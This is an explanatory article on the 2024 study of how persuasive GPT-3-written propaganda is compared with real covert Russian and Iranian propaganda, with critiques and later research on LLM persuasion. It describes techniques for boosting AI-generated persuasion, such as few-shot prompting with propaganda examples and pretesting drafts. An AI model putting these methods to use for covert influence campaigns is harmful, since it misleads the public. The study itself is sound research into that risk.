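# Jason Chao and the study "How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?"

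## Jason Chao, his co-authors and the question they asked

Jason Chao is a former researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a Stanford University group that studied the abuse of social media and other online services. He is the second of five authors on *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues), published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2024. The paper reports a survey experiment with 8,221 adults in the United States. Some of the articles they read came from secret campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Russia or Iran. The others were written by GPT-3, a text-writing AI system that OpenAI released in 2020. The GPT-3 articles were nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda.

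In September 2024 the same five people summarised the work for policymakers in a brief, *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024). Chao was then a master's student in computer science at Stanford. The paper and the brief make up his public record on the risks of AI, and his page at Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, lists nothing else. He wrote both with others, and his co-authors gave the talks and interviews about them, so no view on AI can be attributed to him alone.

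### Covert propaganda and language models

An influence operation is an organised attempt, often by a state and often hidden, to change what a target audience believes or does. Russia's social media campaign around the 2016 US election made the practice widely known and pushed the platforms to spend more on finding and suspending such operations. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the operations still continued on websites, social networks and encrypted messaging apps. Some aim to make a government look good, others to weaken trust in democratic institutions.

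Covert propaganda is persuasive material whose real sponsor is hidden from the reader. It can build on real events. One article from the study, summarised in Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023), discussed a real American strike in Syria, which was a response to the Syrian government's chemical attack on its own people. The article claimed that the US government's true aim was to control an oil-rich region. Another article made the plainly false claim that Saudi Arabia would pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico.

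The people behind such campaigns have long struggled to write in foreign languages. On a Lawfare podcast, Renée DiResta, the Observatory's former research manager, described operators who posed as young right-wingers and copied existing online content to work around their imperfect English. They even took memes from the activist group Turning Point USA and put their own logos on top. The copying and the language mistakes helped researchers spot them.

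A large language model removes much of this difficulty. It is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write new text in response to an input, called a prompt. The model predicts a likely next word, adds it, and repeats the step to build sentences and paragraphs. A prompt can be an instruction or a few sample documents whose style and structure the model imitates in a new one. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so the model can state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts.

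Alex Stamos, one of the five authors, told a Stanford audience in April 2023 that the "marginal cost has gone effectively to zero for content creation," Washington Monthly reported.

### The five authors

Josh Goldstein, the first author, studies influence operations as a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. Shelby Grossman, a research scholar at the Observatory, had already written with Goldstein on how disinformation changed during 2020. Stamos, a security specialist, was Facebook's chief security officer and left after a dispute with other executives over how to handle Russian activity on the platform. Michael Tomz is a professor of political science at Stanford and chairs the department. The group had the skills the experiment required, including knowledge of real campaigns and the ability to run a language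 model and design a survey. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI paid for the work, according to Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024).

The Observatory's web listing of the paper includes DiResta and omits Stamos. The journal's list, which is the one to follow, has Stamos instead of DiResta, as do the brief and the page of Goldstein's institute.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

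Stamos founded the Observatory in 2019. According to DiResta, its staff worked on influence operations, state-backed propaganda, election rumours, child safety and the effects of generative AI. The project that drew most attention was the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Observatory ran with the University of Washington to track false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. Analysts logged rumours and sometimes reported a post to its platform when it seemed to break the platform's rules.

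Republicans in Congress called this censorship. Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, led an investigation that included subpoenas for documents, and conservative groups sued the Observatory and its researchers three times. The accused denied colluding with the government. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) puts the legal fees of the targeted researchers and institutions in the millions of dollars. The complaints concerned the work on elections and vaccines, not the GPT-3 experiment.

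Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Stanford let DiResta's contract lapse, and Platformer reported in *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* that the team of eight was winding down and that some remaining members had been advised to look for other jobs. Stanford disputed the account. The Stanford Internet Observatory denied in a statement that the university had dismantled it under outside pressure, and said instead that its founding grants would soon run out. Its child safety work, journal and conference would continue under Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication.

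These two explanations overlap, because the political climate also affected the Observatory's funding. Michigan Public cites a Washington Post report that the Observatory had struggled to raise funds in an increasingly hostile setting. For *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, Jackson (2024) interviewed researchers and funders and concluded that foundations were still willing to pay for such research, but universities had become afraid to house it. He wrote that if the Observatory closed, Stanford would be mainly to blame. His interviews covered the field as a whole, not the Observatory's finances, so they weaken the university's explanation without refuting it.

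DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, says outright that Stanford closed the Observatory after lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. She was a defendant and lost her job, so she is not a neutral source, though neither is the university. On 1 July 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed the suit she writes about, finding that the plaintiffs could not trace any action against their accounts to the researchers. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* notes that the dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiffs can try again.

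### From survey to policy brief

The team ran its survey in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report with Goldstein as first author, still listed the study as a working paper titled "Can AI write persuasive propaganda?" Grossman presented the findings under that title at Stanford on 11 April 2023, with Stamos as moderator, and a preprint circulated the same year. She also discussed the research that September on a Tech Policy Press podcast, *Assessing the Problem of Disinformation* (2023). *PNAS Nexus* published the final version on 20 February 2024, more than two years after the survey, and the policy brief followed in September.

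In the seminar announcement, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Can AI Write Persuasive Propaganda?* (2023), the conclusion was that propagandists could create convincing content "if propagandists get access to GPT-3-like models". The published abstract omits this condition. The authors do not comment on the change, but they probably made it because by 2024 anyone with a browser could use a better model than GPT-3, so access was no longer an open question.

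The delay makes the paper less useful as a guide to current systems. The team used GPT-3 davinci, which was already behind the best models when the paper came out, and newer ones have long since surpassed it. The authors knew that stronger models existed and name GPT-4 as an example.

### What earlier research had left open

Researchers had begun to study machine-written news and disinformation before the team started collecting data. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), by Kreps, McCain and Brundage, examined whether people rate AI-generated news articles as credible. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), a CSET report by Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and Sedova, explored what GPT-3 could write for a disinformation campaign. More work appeared while the Stanford study was awaiting publication. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) studied whether people recognise AI-generated content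 as false. Kreps and Kriner (2023) ran a field experiment on whether elected officials reply to machine-written constituent letters.

All of this bears on propaganda, but none of it measures whether anyone changed their mind, which is what a propagandist wants. Someone can find an article credible and keep their earlier opinion, or distrust it and still become a little more inclined to believe its main claim. Testing whether readers recognise a falsehood comes closer, but it tests their judgement of a text without measuring how far the text has changed their views. A legislator's reply to a machine-written letter suggests that the letter passed for a constituent's, but we can't tell from it whether the legislator now thinks differently about the issue.

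The worry about cheap machine-written text also depends on whether it persuades readers. A campaign that can produce thousands of articles gains little except volume if they don't persuade anyone. But if they work about as well as articles by its own writers, it can cut its costs or publish far more, with little loss of effect per article.

That comparison needs a benchmark, and here too earlier studies offered little help. If an AI-written article raised agreement with a claim by ten percentage points, it would be as persuasive as a propagandist's human writers if they also managed ten, but far less persuasive if they managed thirty. Goldstein and colleagues wanted an "ecologically valid" benchmark, meaning one from outside the laboratory, so they compared GPT-3's articles with ones that real propaganda campaigns had published. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before.

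They ran a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign what each respondent reads. With enough respondents, the groups who read different articles are similar on average in age, politics, prior knowledge and everything else. If their answers differ, the reading is the likely cause. An ordinary poll could not show this, because people who seek out an article in daily life often already lean towards its message.

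In the policy brief, the authors reduce the project to one question: "Could foreign actors use AI to generate persuasive propaganda?" They answer yes. The question is narrower than the public debate because it concerns only the text. The experiment supplied the readers, so it did not test how propagandists would reach them, which takes fake accounts or websites that pass for news outlets.

Within those limits, the authors made the task fairly hard for the language model by testing full articles instead of tweets. Language models handle tweets easily, but the quality of their writing usually falls as the text gets longer.

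## How the experiment was run and what it found

### Six pieces of real propaganda

The team started with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long, from the exposed campaigns, which were probably aligned with Russia or Iran, though the evidence for such links is rarely conclusive.

In their policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues link to *Burned After Reading* (2019), in which the Canadian research group Citizen Lab exposed one such campaign. Citizen Lab found 135 fake articles and 72 web addresses, most of which imitated well-known news outlets. The operators copied the look of a site such as Bloomberg or The Guardian, published a false story on the copy, and promoted it on Twitter through invented journalists and activists. Once the story had spread, they usually deleted it and redirected the link to the real outlet. Citizen Lab concluded with moderate confidence that the network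 was aligned with Iran.

A fake news campaign linked to Iran ran the headline "Saudi Arabia funds the US Mexico border Wall" on a site made to look like The Atlantic, according to the South China Morning Post's *Report by Canadian internet watchdog links global fake news campaign to Iran*. The study's article about the border wall makes the same odd claim, so it probably came from this campaign.

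For each article the researchers wrote a thesis statement, a one-sentence summary of what they thought the propagandist wanted readers to believe. This took some judgement, because some of the articles made several points. In slightly reworded form, the six statements are:

| Topic | Claim |
|---|---|
| Drones | Most American drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, not terrorists |
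| Iran | Sanctions on Iran and Russia have helped the US control European businesses and governments |
| Syria Chemical | The US faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base |
| Syria Medical | Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria |
| Syria Oil | The US attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region |
| Wall | Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border |

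The authors describe several of the six claims as false or debatable. The claims did not all need to be false, because the authors were testing whether an article could raise agreement with its message.

### How GPT-3 wrote its versions

Researchers once usually prepared a language model for a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and showed that it could often do a new task with only a few examples in the prompt and no further training. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. When Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 three earlier news articles, it wrote short news stories that people had difficulty telling from human work.

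Goldstein and colleagues used the same method for propaganda. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 three propaganda articles about unrelated subjects, plus one or two sentences from the original article that contained its main point. The examples guided the style and structure, and the excerpt supplied the subject. GPT-3 then wrote a title and an article, and had to produce the supporting detail itself because the examples were about other subjects.

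GPT-3 writes something different each time, so the team generated three articles per topic, 18 in all, to avoid judging it on a single unusually good or bad one. They discarded any output under 686 or over 1,936 characters, which kept the articles within 10% of the lengths of the shortest and longest human-written ones. They applied no other filter, so an article stayed in even if it rambled or missed the point.

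The quality of the articles was uneven. Goldstein and colleagues' supplementary material includes one of the drone articles, headlined "80% of US Drone Attacks Target Civilians – Report". Like a news report, it attributes a count of 966 civilian deaths in Pakistan to a British investigative group and gives dates and a list of countries. It then gives contradictory averages of seven deaths a month and four a week.

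### The survey

The team recruited respondents through Lucid, a survey company that uses quota sampling so that the sample resembles the US adult population in geography and demographics. Quota sampling is not random, so the sample could still differ from the population in ways that the quotas don't cover.

The authors preregistered the study, putting the design and analysis plan on public record before they knew the results. Under the plan, respondents could not continue if they failed attention checks at the start, which catch people who click through without reading. The authors also excluded anyone who finished the survey in under three minutes, which left 8,221 people.

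Each respondent first rated the thesis statements for four of the six topics, chosen at random, without having read an article on them. These ratings were the control. The respondent then read one article on each of the two remaining topics, one of which was always Syria, and rated the matching statements. Some of the articles were original propaganda, and GPT-3 wrote the others.

Each participant served as a control on four topics and read propaganda on two, which gives roughly 32,900 control answers and 16,400 answers after reading. The comparison is fair because chance decided who read about drones, for example, and who rated the drone statement without reading. The authors' margins of error allow for the fact that one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Stanford HAI's news story describes a control group, a group that read human propaganda and a group that read GPT-3's, but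 the paper's design had no such separate groups.

Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the authors summarised the answers in two ways. Percent agreement, their headline measure, is the share of people who agreed or strongly agreed. Scaled agreement is the average answer, scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 100 for "strongly agree" in steps of 25. It captures shifts that percent agreement misses, such as a move from "strongly disagree" to the neutral midpoint. The overall patterns were similar on both measures.

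The authors gave each topic and each GPT-3 article equal weight when they averaged the results, so that any that happened to get more readers would not count for more.

Two boards reviewed the risks of showing false claims to thousands of people. Stanford's Institutional Review Board considered the risks to respondents, and an Ethics Review Board for AI research considered the risks to society. HAI had created a board of that name for the research it funds, because ordinary review boards assess harm to participants, not to society. All respondents gave informed consent, and after the survey the team told them that the articles came from propaganda sources and might have contained false information.

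The paper might also have given propagandists ideas. The authors thought this risk was small, because propagandists have been quick to adopt new technology and probably already knew what language models could do. They judged that the benefit of measuring the danger outweighed the risk.

### How persuasive the articles were

Among respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with a thesis statement. Agreement rose to 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read an article written by GPT-3.

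About a quarter of people agreed without reading any article, so the effect of reading one is the increase above that level. The original propaganda raised agreement by 23.0 percentage points. GPT-3's articles raised it by 19.1 points, about 83% as much, with nobody improving the prompt or choosing among the articles.

Most of GPT-3's articles did about as well as the original on the same topic. Three were significantly worse on both measures: the third article on Syria Oil and the second and third on the Wall. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Results for single articles are less certain than the averages because only about 2,700 people read about each topic, and they were split among the original and several GPT-3 versions.

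The authors found no substantial differences in the effects when they divided the sample by demographic traits, party, ideology, news consumption, time spent on social media and other factors. They concluded that AI-generated propaganda could appeal to a wide range of people. The choice of topics may help explain this. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that people may not know much about these foreign policy issues or have firm opinions on them, and that propaganda might have less effect on something like the choice between two candidates. The similar results across parties may therefore not hold for questions on which Democrats and Republicans already disagree.

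### What human help added

In human-machine teaming, a propagandist improves a model's work by editing the prompt, selecting among the outputs, or both. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* had already found in 2021 that GPT-3 did better with a skilled operator and editor. The report also tested persuasion, which was unusual in the earlier research. Respondents saw five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, and the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. But the messages were much shorter than articles, and the test did not compare GPT-3 with real propagandists.

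Goldstein and colleagues made that comparison for several forms of human help:

| What respondents read | Percent agreement | Gain over control, in points | Gain as a share of the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article (control) | 24.4 | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4 | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5 | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without the 2 articles that missed the thesis | 45.6 | 21.2 | 92% |
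| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4 | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and best of three articles | 52.7 | 28.3 | 123% |

In the simplest form of help, someone read all 18 articles and removed the two in which neither the title nor the body made the claim in the thesis statement. This raised agreement from 43.5% to 45.6%, and the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

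To lower the average that much, the two articles must have scored about 19 points below the rest. That gap is roughly the whole effect of a typical GPT-3 article, so the two probably persuaded hardly anyone of the intended claim, as one would expect if neither article made that claim. CSET had listed a lack of focus among GPT-3's weaknesses as a writer, and these two articles fit that description.

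In the brief, Goldstein and colleagues go a little too far when they attribute the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda to these two articles. Removing them closes 2.1 of the 3.9 points, and the other 1.8 could be chance or a small real difference. Three of GPT-3's articles also did significantly worse than the originals, and only two left out the thesis, so at least one must have made the right claim and still persuaded fewer people.

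The researchers also tried improving the prompt. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, perhaps because its writers were not native English speakers. Citizen Lab noticed the same thing in the Iran-aligned campaign. A model given examples in a few-shot prompt may imitate their errors. To simulate a propagandist fluent in English, the researchers cleaned up the three example articles and replaced the excerpt from the original with their own thesis statement. Agreement reached 46.4% without anyone rewriting the articles GPT-3 produced. This was one point below the original propaganda, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

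Agreement was highest, at 52.7%, when the authors combined the edited prompts with the best-performing of the three articles on each topic. That is 5.3 points above the original propaganda, although picking the winners after seeing their scores is bound to raise the average. In a Stanford HAI news story, Michael Tomz says the team edited the input and discarded articles that failed to make the intended point, and the story attributes the result of nearly 53% to those steps. The figure in the paper comes from using only the best-performing article on each topic, which is a much stricter selection. To do the same, a propagandist would have to guess which article would work best or test them on readers first. The authors suggest that propagandists could crowdsource the choice.

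### Trust and writing style

The authors saw a possible bias in their method. They had decided what the main point of each original article was, given GPT-3 a sentence or two expressing that point, and then asked respondents whether they agreed with it. If they had misread an article, GPT-3's text would have supported the claim in the survey while the original supported a different one, making the original look less persuasive than it was. The risk was greatest with the edited prompts, which contained the exact statement that respondents would rate.

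The researchers compared the articles on four questions that did not depend on the thesis statements. To measure credibility, they asked whether the article was trustworthy and whether its purpose was to report facts or to convince the reader of a viewpoint. To measure style, they asked whether it was well written and whether the author's first language seemed to be English. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the original propaganda on all four.

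This makes it less likely that GPT-3 did well only because the survey favoured it, but doesn't rule it out, because an article can be clear and credible while arguing for a different point from the one in the survey. The authors also wanted to know whether GPT-3's articles would stand out among the propaganda already online. The articles probably wouldn't, and the ratings are better evidence for that.

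The authors acknowledge that the original propaganda set a low standard. Only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy and 52.4% thought it well written, yet it nearly doubled agreement with its claims. The authors expected newer models to do better than GPT-3.

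## What the survey measured, and what stronger models have shown since

### Agreement, deference and belief

A couple of weeks after the paper came out, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2024) reviewed it in his newsletter, *Reasonable People*. He praised the authors for preregistering their analysis, recording where they departed from the plan, and sharing their articles, data and code. He was 90% sure that he would get the same result if he repeated the study, but he doubted that the result showed persuasion.

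Stafford's main worry was a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they sense what the survey expects. Someone who has just read that Saudi Arabia would help pay for the border wall, and doesn't much care either way, might tick "agree" just because the article said so. Stafford thought this a perfectly reasonable response.

Such a respondent might be agreeing only to please the researchers, in which case the change is an artefact of the survey. Or they might be deferring to the article, as people often do when they read about distant places, and form a weak new belief. That belief would be useful to a propagandist even if it faded within a week. The survey can't separate the two cases because it measured agreement only once, right after the reading.

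Stafford added that the respondents had little at stake. They clicked through some screens of text, and nobody asked them to bet on their answers or checked how they later voted. People fear propaganda because it might create lasting beliefs, overturn old ones or lead to acts with serious consequences, such as supporting a war, and the study tested none of this. In his view, the study showed that language models could make propaganda easier to write, but not that the propaganda persuades people.

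These objections matter less for the comparison between GPT-3 and the human propagandists. Respondents answered the same questions in the same setting regardless of who wrote the article, so obliging or careless answers should raise both scores by about the same amount. The effects of 23.0 percentage points for the original propaganda and 19.1 for GPT-3 may both be too large, but the 3.9-point gap should be about right.

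The ratio is less certain. GPT-3's effect was 83% of the original's. If ten points of each effect came from politeness, the real effects would be 13.0 points for the original and 9.1 for GPT-3, a ratio of only 70%. If nobody changed their mind at all, the survey would show only that GPT-3 can state a claim clearly enough for readers to recognise it and go along with it.

Stafford also drew on Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who thinks people are much less gullible than is commonly believed. In Stafford's summary of the argument, propaganda encourages people to express what they already believe, helps them coordinate, and signals which opinions the government accepts, but there is no good evidence that it has ever persuaded anyone without those effects. In the abstract of his talk *Not born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) points to failures of mass persuasion "from Nazi propaganda to American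 presidential campaigns". He attributes these failures to psychological mechanisms that let people evaluate what others tell them and reject what is false or harmful.

Agreement nearly doubled in the study, which seems to contradict him, but readers can only test a claim against what they already know. That fits Goldstein's caveat that opinions on obscure foreign policy probably change more easily than votes. His co-author Michael Tomz replied in the same Stanford HAI story that small margins often decide elections, so even a small effect could matter.

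Experiments on more familiar issues have found smaller effects. For *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,829 Americans in late 2022 about policies such as a ban on assault weapons and a carbon tax. Respondents gave their opinion before and after reading a short message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, while a control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. The AI messages raised support by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the three experiments also included messages by ordinary people, which did about as well.

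These figures aren't directly comparable with the propaganda study's. A respondent who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" is fully counted in the percentage who agree, but moves only 25 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of topic probably also accounts for part of the difference.

### The best of three articles

Stafford dismissed one result outright, the 52.7% agreement that GPT-3 reached with edited prompts and the best of three articles on each topic. He argued that choosing the best articles after seeing the results inflates the average.

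Suppose three equally persuasive articles would each win the agreement of 46% of the population. Researchers show each one to a different random sample of 400 people. The scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a typical set is 44%, 46% and 48%. Anyone who reports only the highest score will report 48%, even though no article is better than the others. On average, the highest of three such scores exceeds the true value by about 0.85 standard deviations, or 2.1 points in this example.

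Luck of this kind can't explain the whole result. The best articles scored 6.3 points above the 46.4% average for edited prompts. If the roughly 2,700 readers on each topic were spread evenly over the original and six GPT-3 versions, each article had just under 400 readers, and luck alone would have added only about two points. Some articles must therefore have been better than others, and most of the top scorers did well because they were better. A calculation that assumes normally distributed differences of similar size on every topic suggests that about five and a half of the 6.3 points would remain if the articles were tested on new readers. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six sets of three articles, but it would still leave GPT-3 ahead of the original propaganda. Stafford was therefore right about the bias but probably wrong that the result means nothing.

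A propagandist could get the real part of this gain by pretesting several drafts on a few hundred people and publishing the most persuasive one. Choosing by taste seems to work less well. When Bai and colleagues had people pick one of five AI messages, the chosen messages did only about 0.9 points better than unselected ones, and the difference just missed statistical significance.

Pretesting can add more when drafts differ more in how persuasive they are. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) estimated that messages' effects averaged 5.8 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points after allowing for sampling noise. Someone who could always identify the best of three messages would therefore gain about 2.9 points over picking at random, which is half the average effect. The gain would probably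 be smaller with a good model, because some of the messages in this experiment came from tiny models that wrote incoherent text.

### Single messages from stronger models

Goldstein and colleagues suggested that their estimates might be a lower bound on the "relative persuasive potential" of language models, because newer models outperform GPT-3 and a propagandist could show people many articles instead of one.

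The 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tests the first reason well because it used single messages of about 200 words, close in length to the propaganda articles. The researchers had 24 models write about ten American political issues, including immigration and affirmative action. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the strongest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults each gave their opinion on one issue after reading an AI message, a human one or nothing.

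Larger models were more persuasive, but each further gain of about three points required ten times as many parameters. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not significantly outperform Qwen1.5-7B, which has only seven billion parameters. No model significantly outperformed the human-written messages, which the researchers had taken from earlier work that found them persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why the larger models were more persuasive. They found that persuasiveness was associated with "task completion", meaning whether a message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, but not with emotional language, moral language or message length. Once they adjusted for task completion, model size no longer made a significant difference. The strongest models already had perfect task completion scores. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and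 they warn that other differences between the models could explain the pattern.

Still, it fits what happened with the propaganda articles, where removing the two that missed the intended claim raised GPT-3's average. A newer model would rarely miss the claim, so it should be as persuasive as the original propaganda without a human editor. The scaling experiment gives much less reason to expect it to be far more persuasive.

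Later models have had effects in the same range as those in the 2024 experiment. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of British experiments mainly about chatbots, in which some participants only read a 200-word message. Messages by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and those by GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9. The country and issues differ from those in the 2024 experiment.

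*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, including the propaganda study. The studies had 17,422 participants in total. AI and humans were about equally persuasive overall, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

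That average combines very different comparisons. The humans included ordinary people, paid persuaders and propagandists, and the AI models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in both single messages and conversations. About three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain it by model, format and subject, but with only 12 estimates, their combined analysis could easily have fitted noise. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, so the analysis doesn't cover later models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that AI is as persuasive as human experts in static text.

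Nobody appears to have repeated the propaganda comparison with a current model. The closest later work is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which compared articles that a real propaganda site published before and after it adopted AI tools.

A repeat of the study could turn out better for AI than the general studies suggest. The human messages in the scaling experiment had already proved persuasive, whereas the covert propaganda contained typos and most readers did not find it trustworthy. A model that only matched those messages might therefore still beat the propaganda. But GPT-3's articles from edited prompts, which aimed at better English, were no more persuasive on average than the original propaganda, so better English alone may not help much.

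### Conversations instead of articles

The largest persuasive effects reported since GPT-3 come from chatbots that argue with people. These results matter for the wider risk of AI persuasion, but they are poor evidence of how persuasive AI-written articles are, because a chatbot can answer objections and hold someone's attention for several minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults for *The levers of political persuasion* and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversation was more persuasive than a static message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5.

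The researchers also recontacted participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. This partly answers Stafford's objection about lasting belief, because people who had only been humouring the researchers would have little reason to keep doing so a month later. But more than half of the effect had gone, and an article that takes a minute to read may influence people for less time than a conversation.

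Training and instructions mattered more than size. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also automated a form of pretesting. At each turn, a model produced at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

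The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. It also made the strongest models less accurate. In fact-checking, 78% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were rated accurate under other instructions, but only 62% under this one.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people. The inaccuracy more likely arises because models that pack in more claims run out of true ones. An honest campaigner would have to worry about this, but a propagandist might not.

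The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, training and instructions. They chose the winning combinations on one part of the data and measured their effect on another, which avoids the bias in the best-of-three result. The estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. They ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first experiment, an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with the chatbots raised it by 20.3.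 On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9, a figure Chen and colleagues adapted from an earlier study because a technical fault had left the video blank.

The second experiment compared newer models with one another and included no advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The instruction to use information increased Claude's and Grok's effects but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0, so the British finding about facts does not hold for every model.

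Chatbots thus outperformed a common form of human campaigning, but they had more time and could reply to participants. A typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. These differences may explain the advantage just as well as any skill in the writing. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so their results raise the same doubts as the propaganda study about demand effects and whether the persuasion lasts.

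Another British project measured behaviour, which Stafford had found missing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talk to participants about one of eight real petitions. They measured whether participants signed the petition and how much money they gave to the organisation behind it, which are small commitments but larger ones than ticking "agree". To count as having signed, a participant had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. They also increased donations.

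The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the result is a reason not to use agreement as a substitute for measuring action.

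It also bears on Mercier's argument. The conversations won signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause, much as he would expect, but changed attitudes mainly among people who did not. The change in attitudes is harder to reconcile with the strong claim that propaganda never persuades anyone. However, the participants were paid for their attention, and the study did not hide that they were talking to an AI, so the setting was very different from that of covert propaganda.

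### Repeated exposure

The second reason for a lower bound has been tested less. Goldstein and colleagues cite research on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after encountering it repeatedly. A language model could also word one story in many ways, so that the story seems to come from several independent people. That might make the story more convincing and the campaign harder to detect. But none of the later experiments described here showed the same person a series of AI articles making one claim.

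Repetition alone would not improve AI's standing relative to human writers, because propagandists can repeat messages without AI. AI's advantage is its lower cost, which increases the total effect only if the propagandist publishes more propaganda and the audience reads more of it.

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) doubt that a larger supply of false stories would bring a larger audience. They note that such stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them, and a small group of highly active people does most of the reading. Attention is limited, and reaching people costs more than writing for them. Their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

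A survey removes this obstacle by showing everyone the article. The estimate may therefore overstate what a campaign would achieve among people free to scroll past, even if it is a lower bound on how well AI can write compared with propagandists. Stafford likewise doubted that a shortage of text was holding propaganda back. He bet that AI would do harm through false identities and communities, not through persuasive writing itself.

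## AI text in real influence operations

### From text to effect

Before a propaganda article can change anyone's mind, someone has to write it, place it on a website or account that looks credible, and get people to read it. Goldstein and colleagues tested the writing and its effect on readers, but used a survey in place of publishing the articles and finding an audience.

Outside a survey, the effect of propaganda depends on how many people read it. If an article had the same 19-point effect as GPT-3's, about 190 more people would agree with its claim if 1,000 read it, and about two more if ten did. Goldstein has warned that text on a website nobody visits has little impact.

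Chao and his co-authors expected AI to lower costs, vary the wording of propaganda, and free up effort for building fake accounts and websites. A campaign could then reach more people even if its articles became no more persuasive. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, was less sure that AI solves the problem of reaching people. In 2024, LAist quoted him as saying that AI increases volume and improves translation, but that a campaign will still struggle without a credible way to reach an audience.

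### DC Weekly before and after AI

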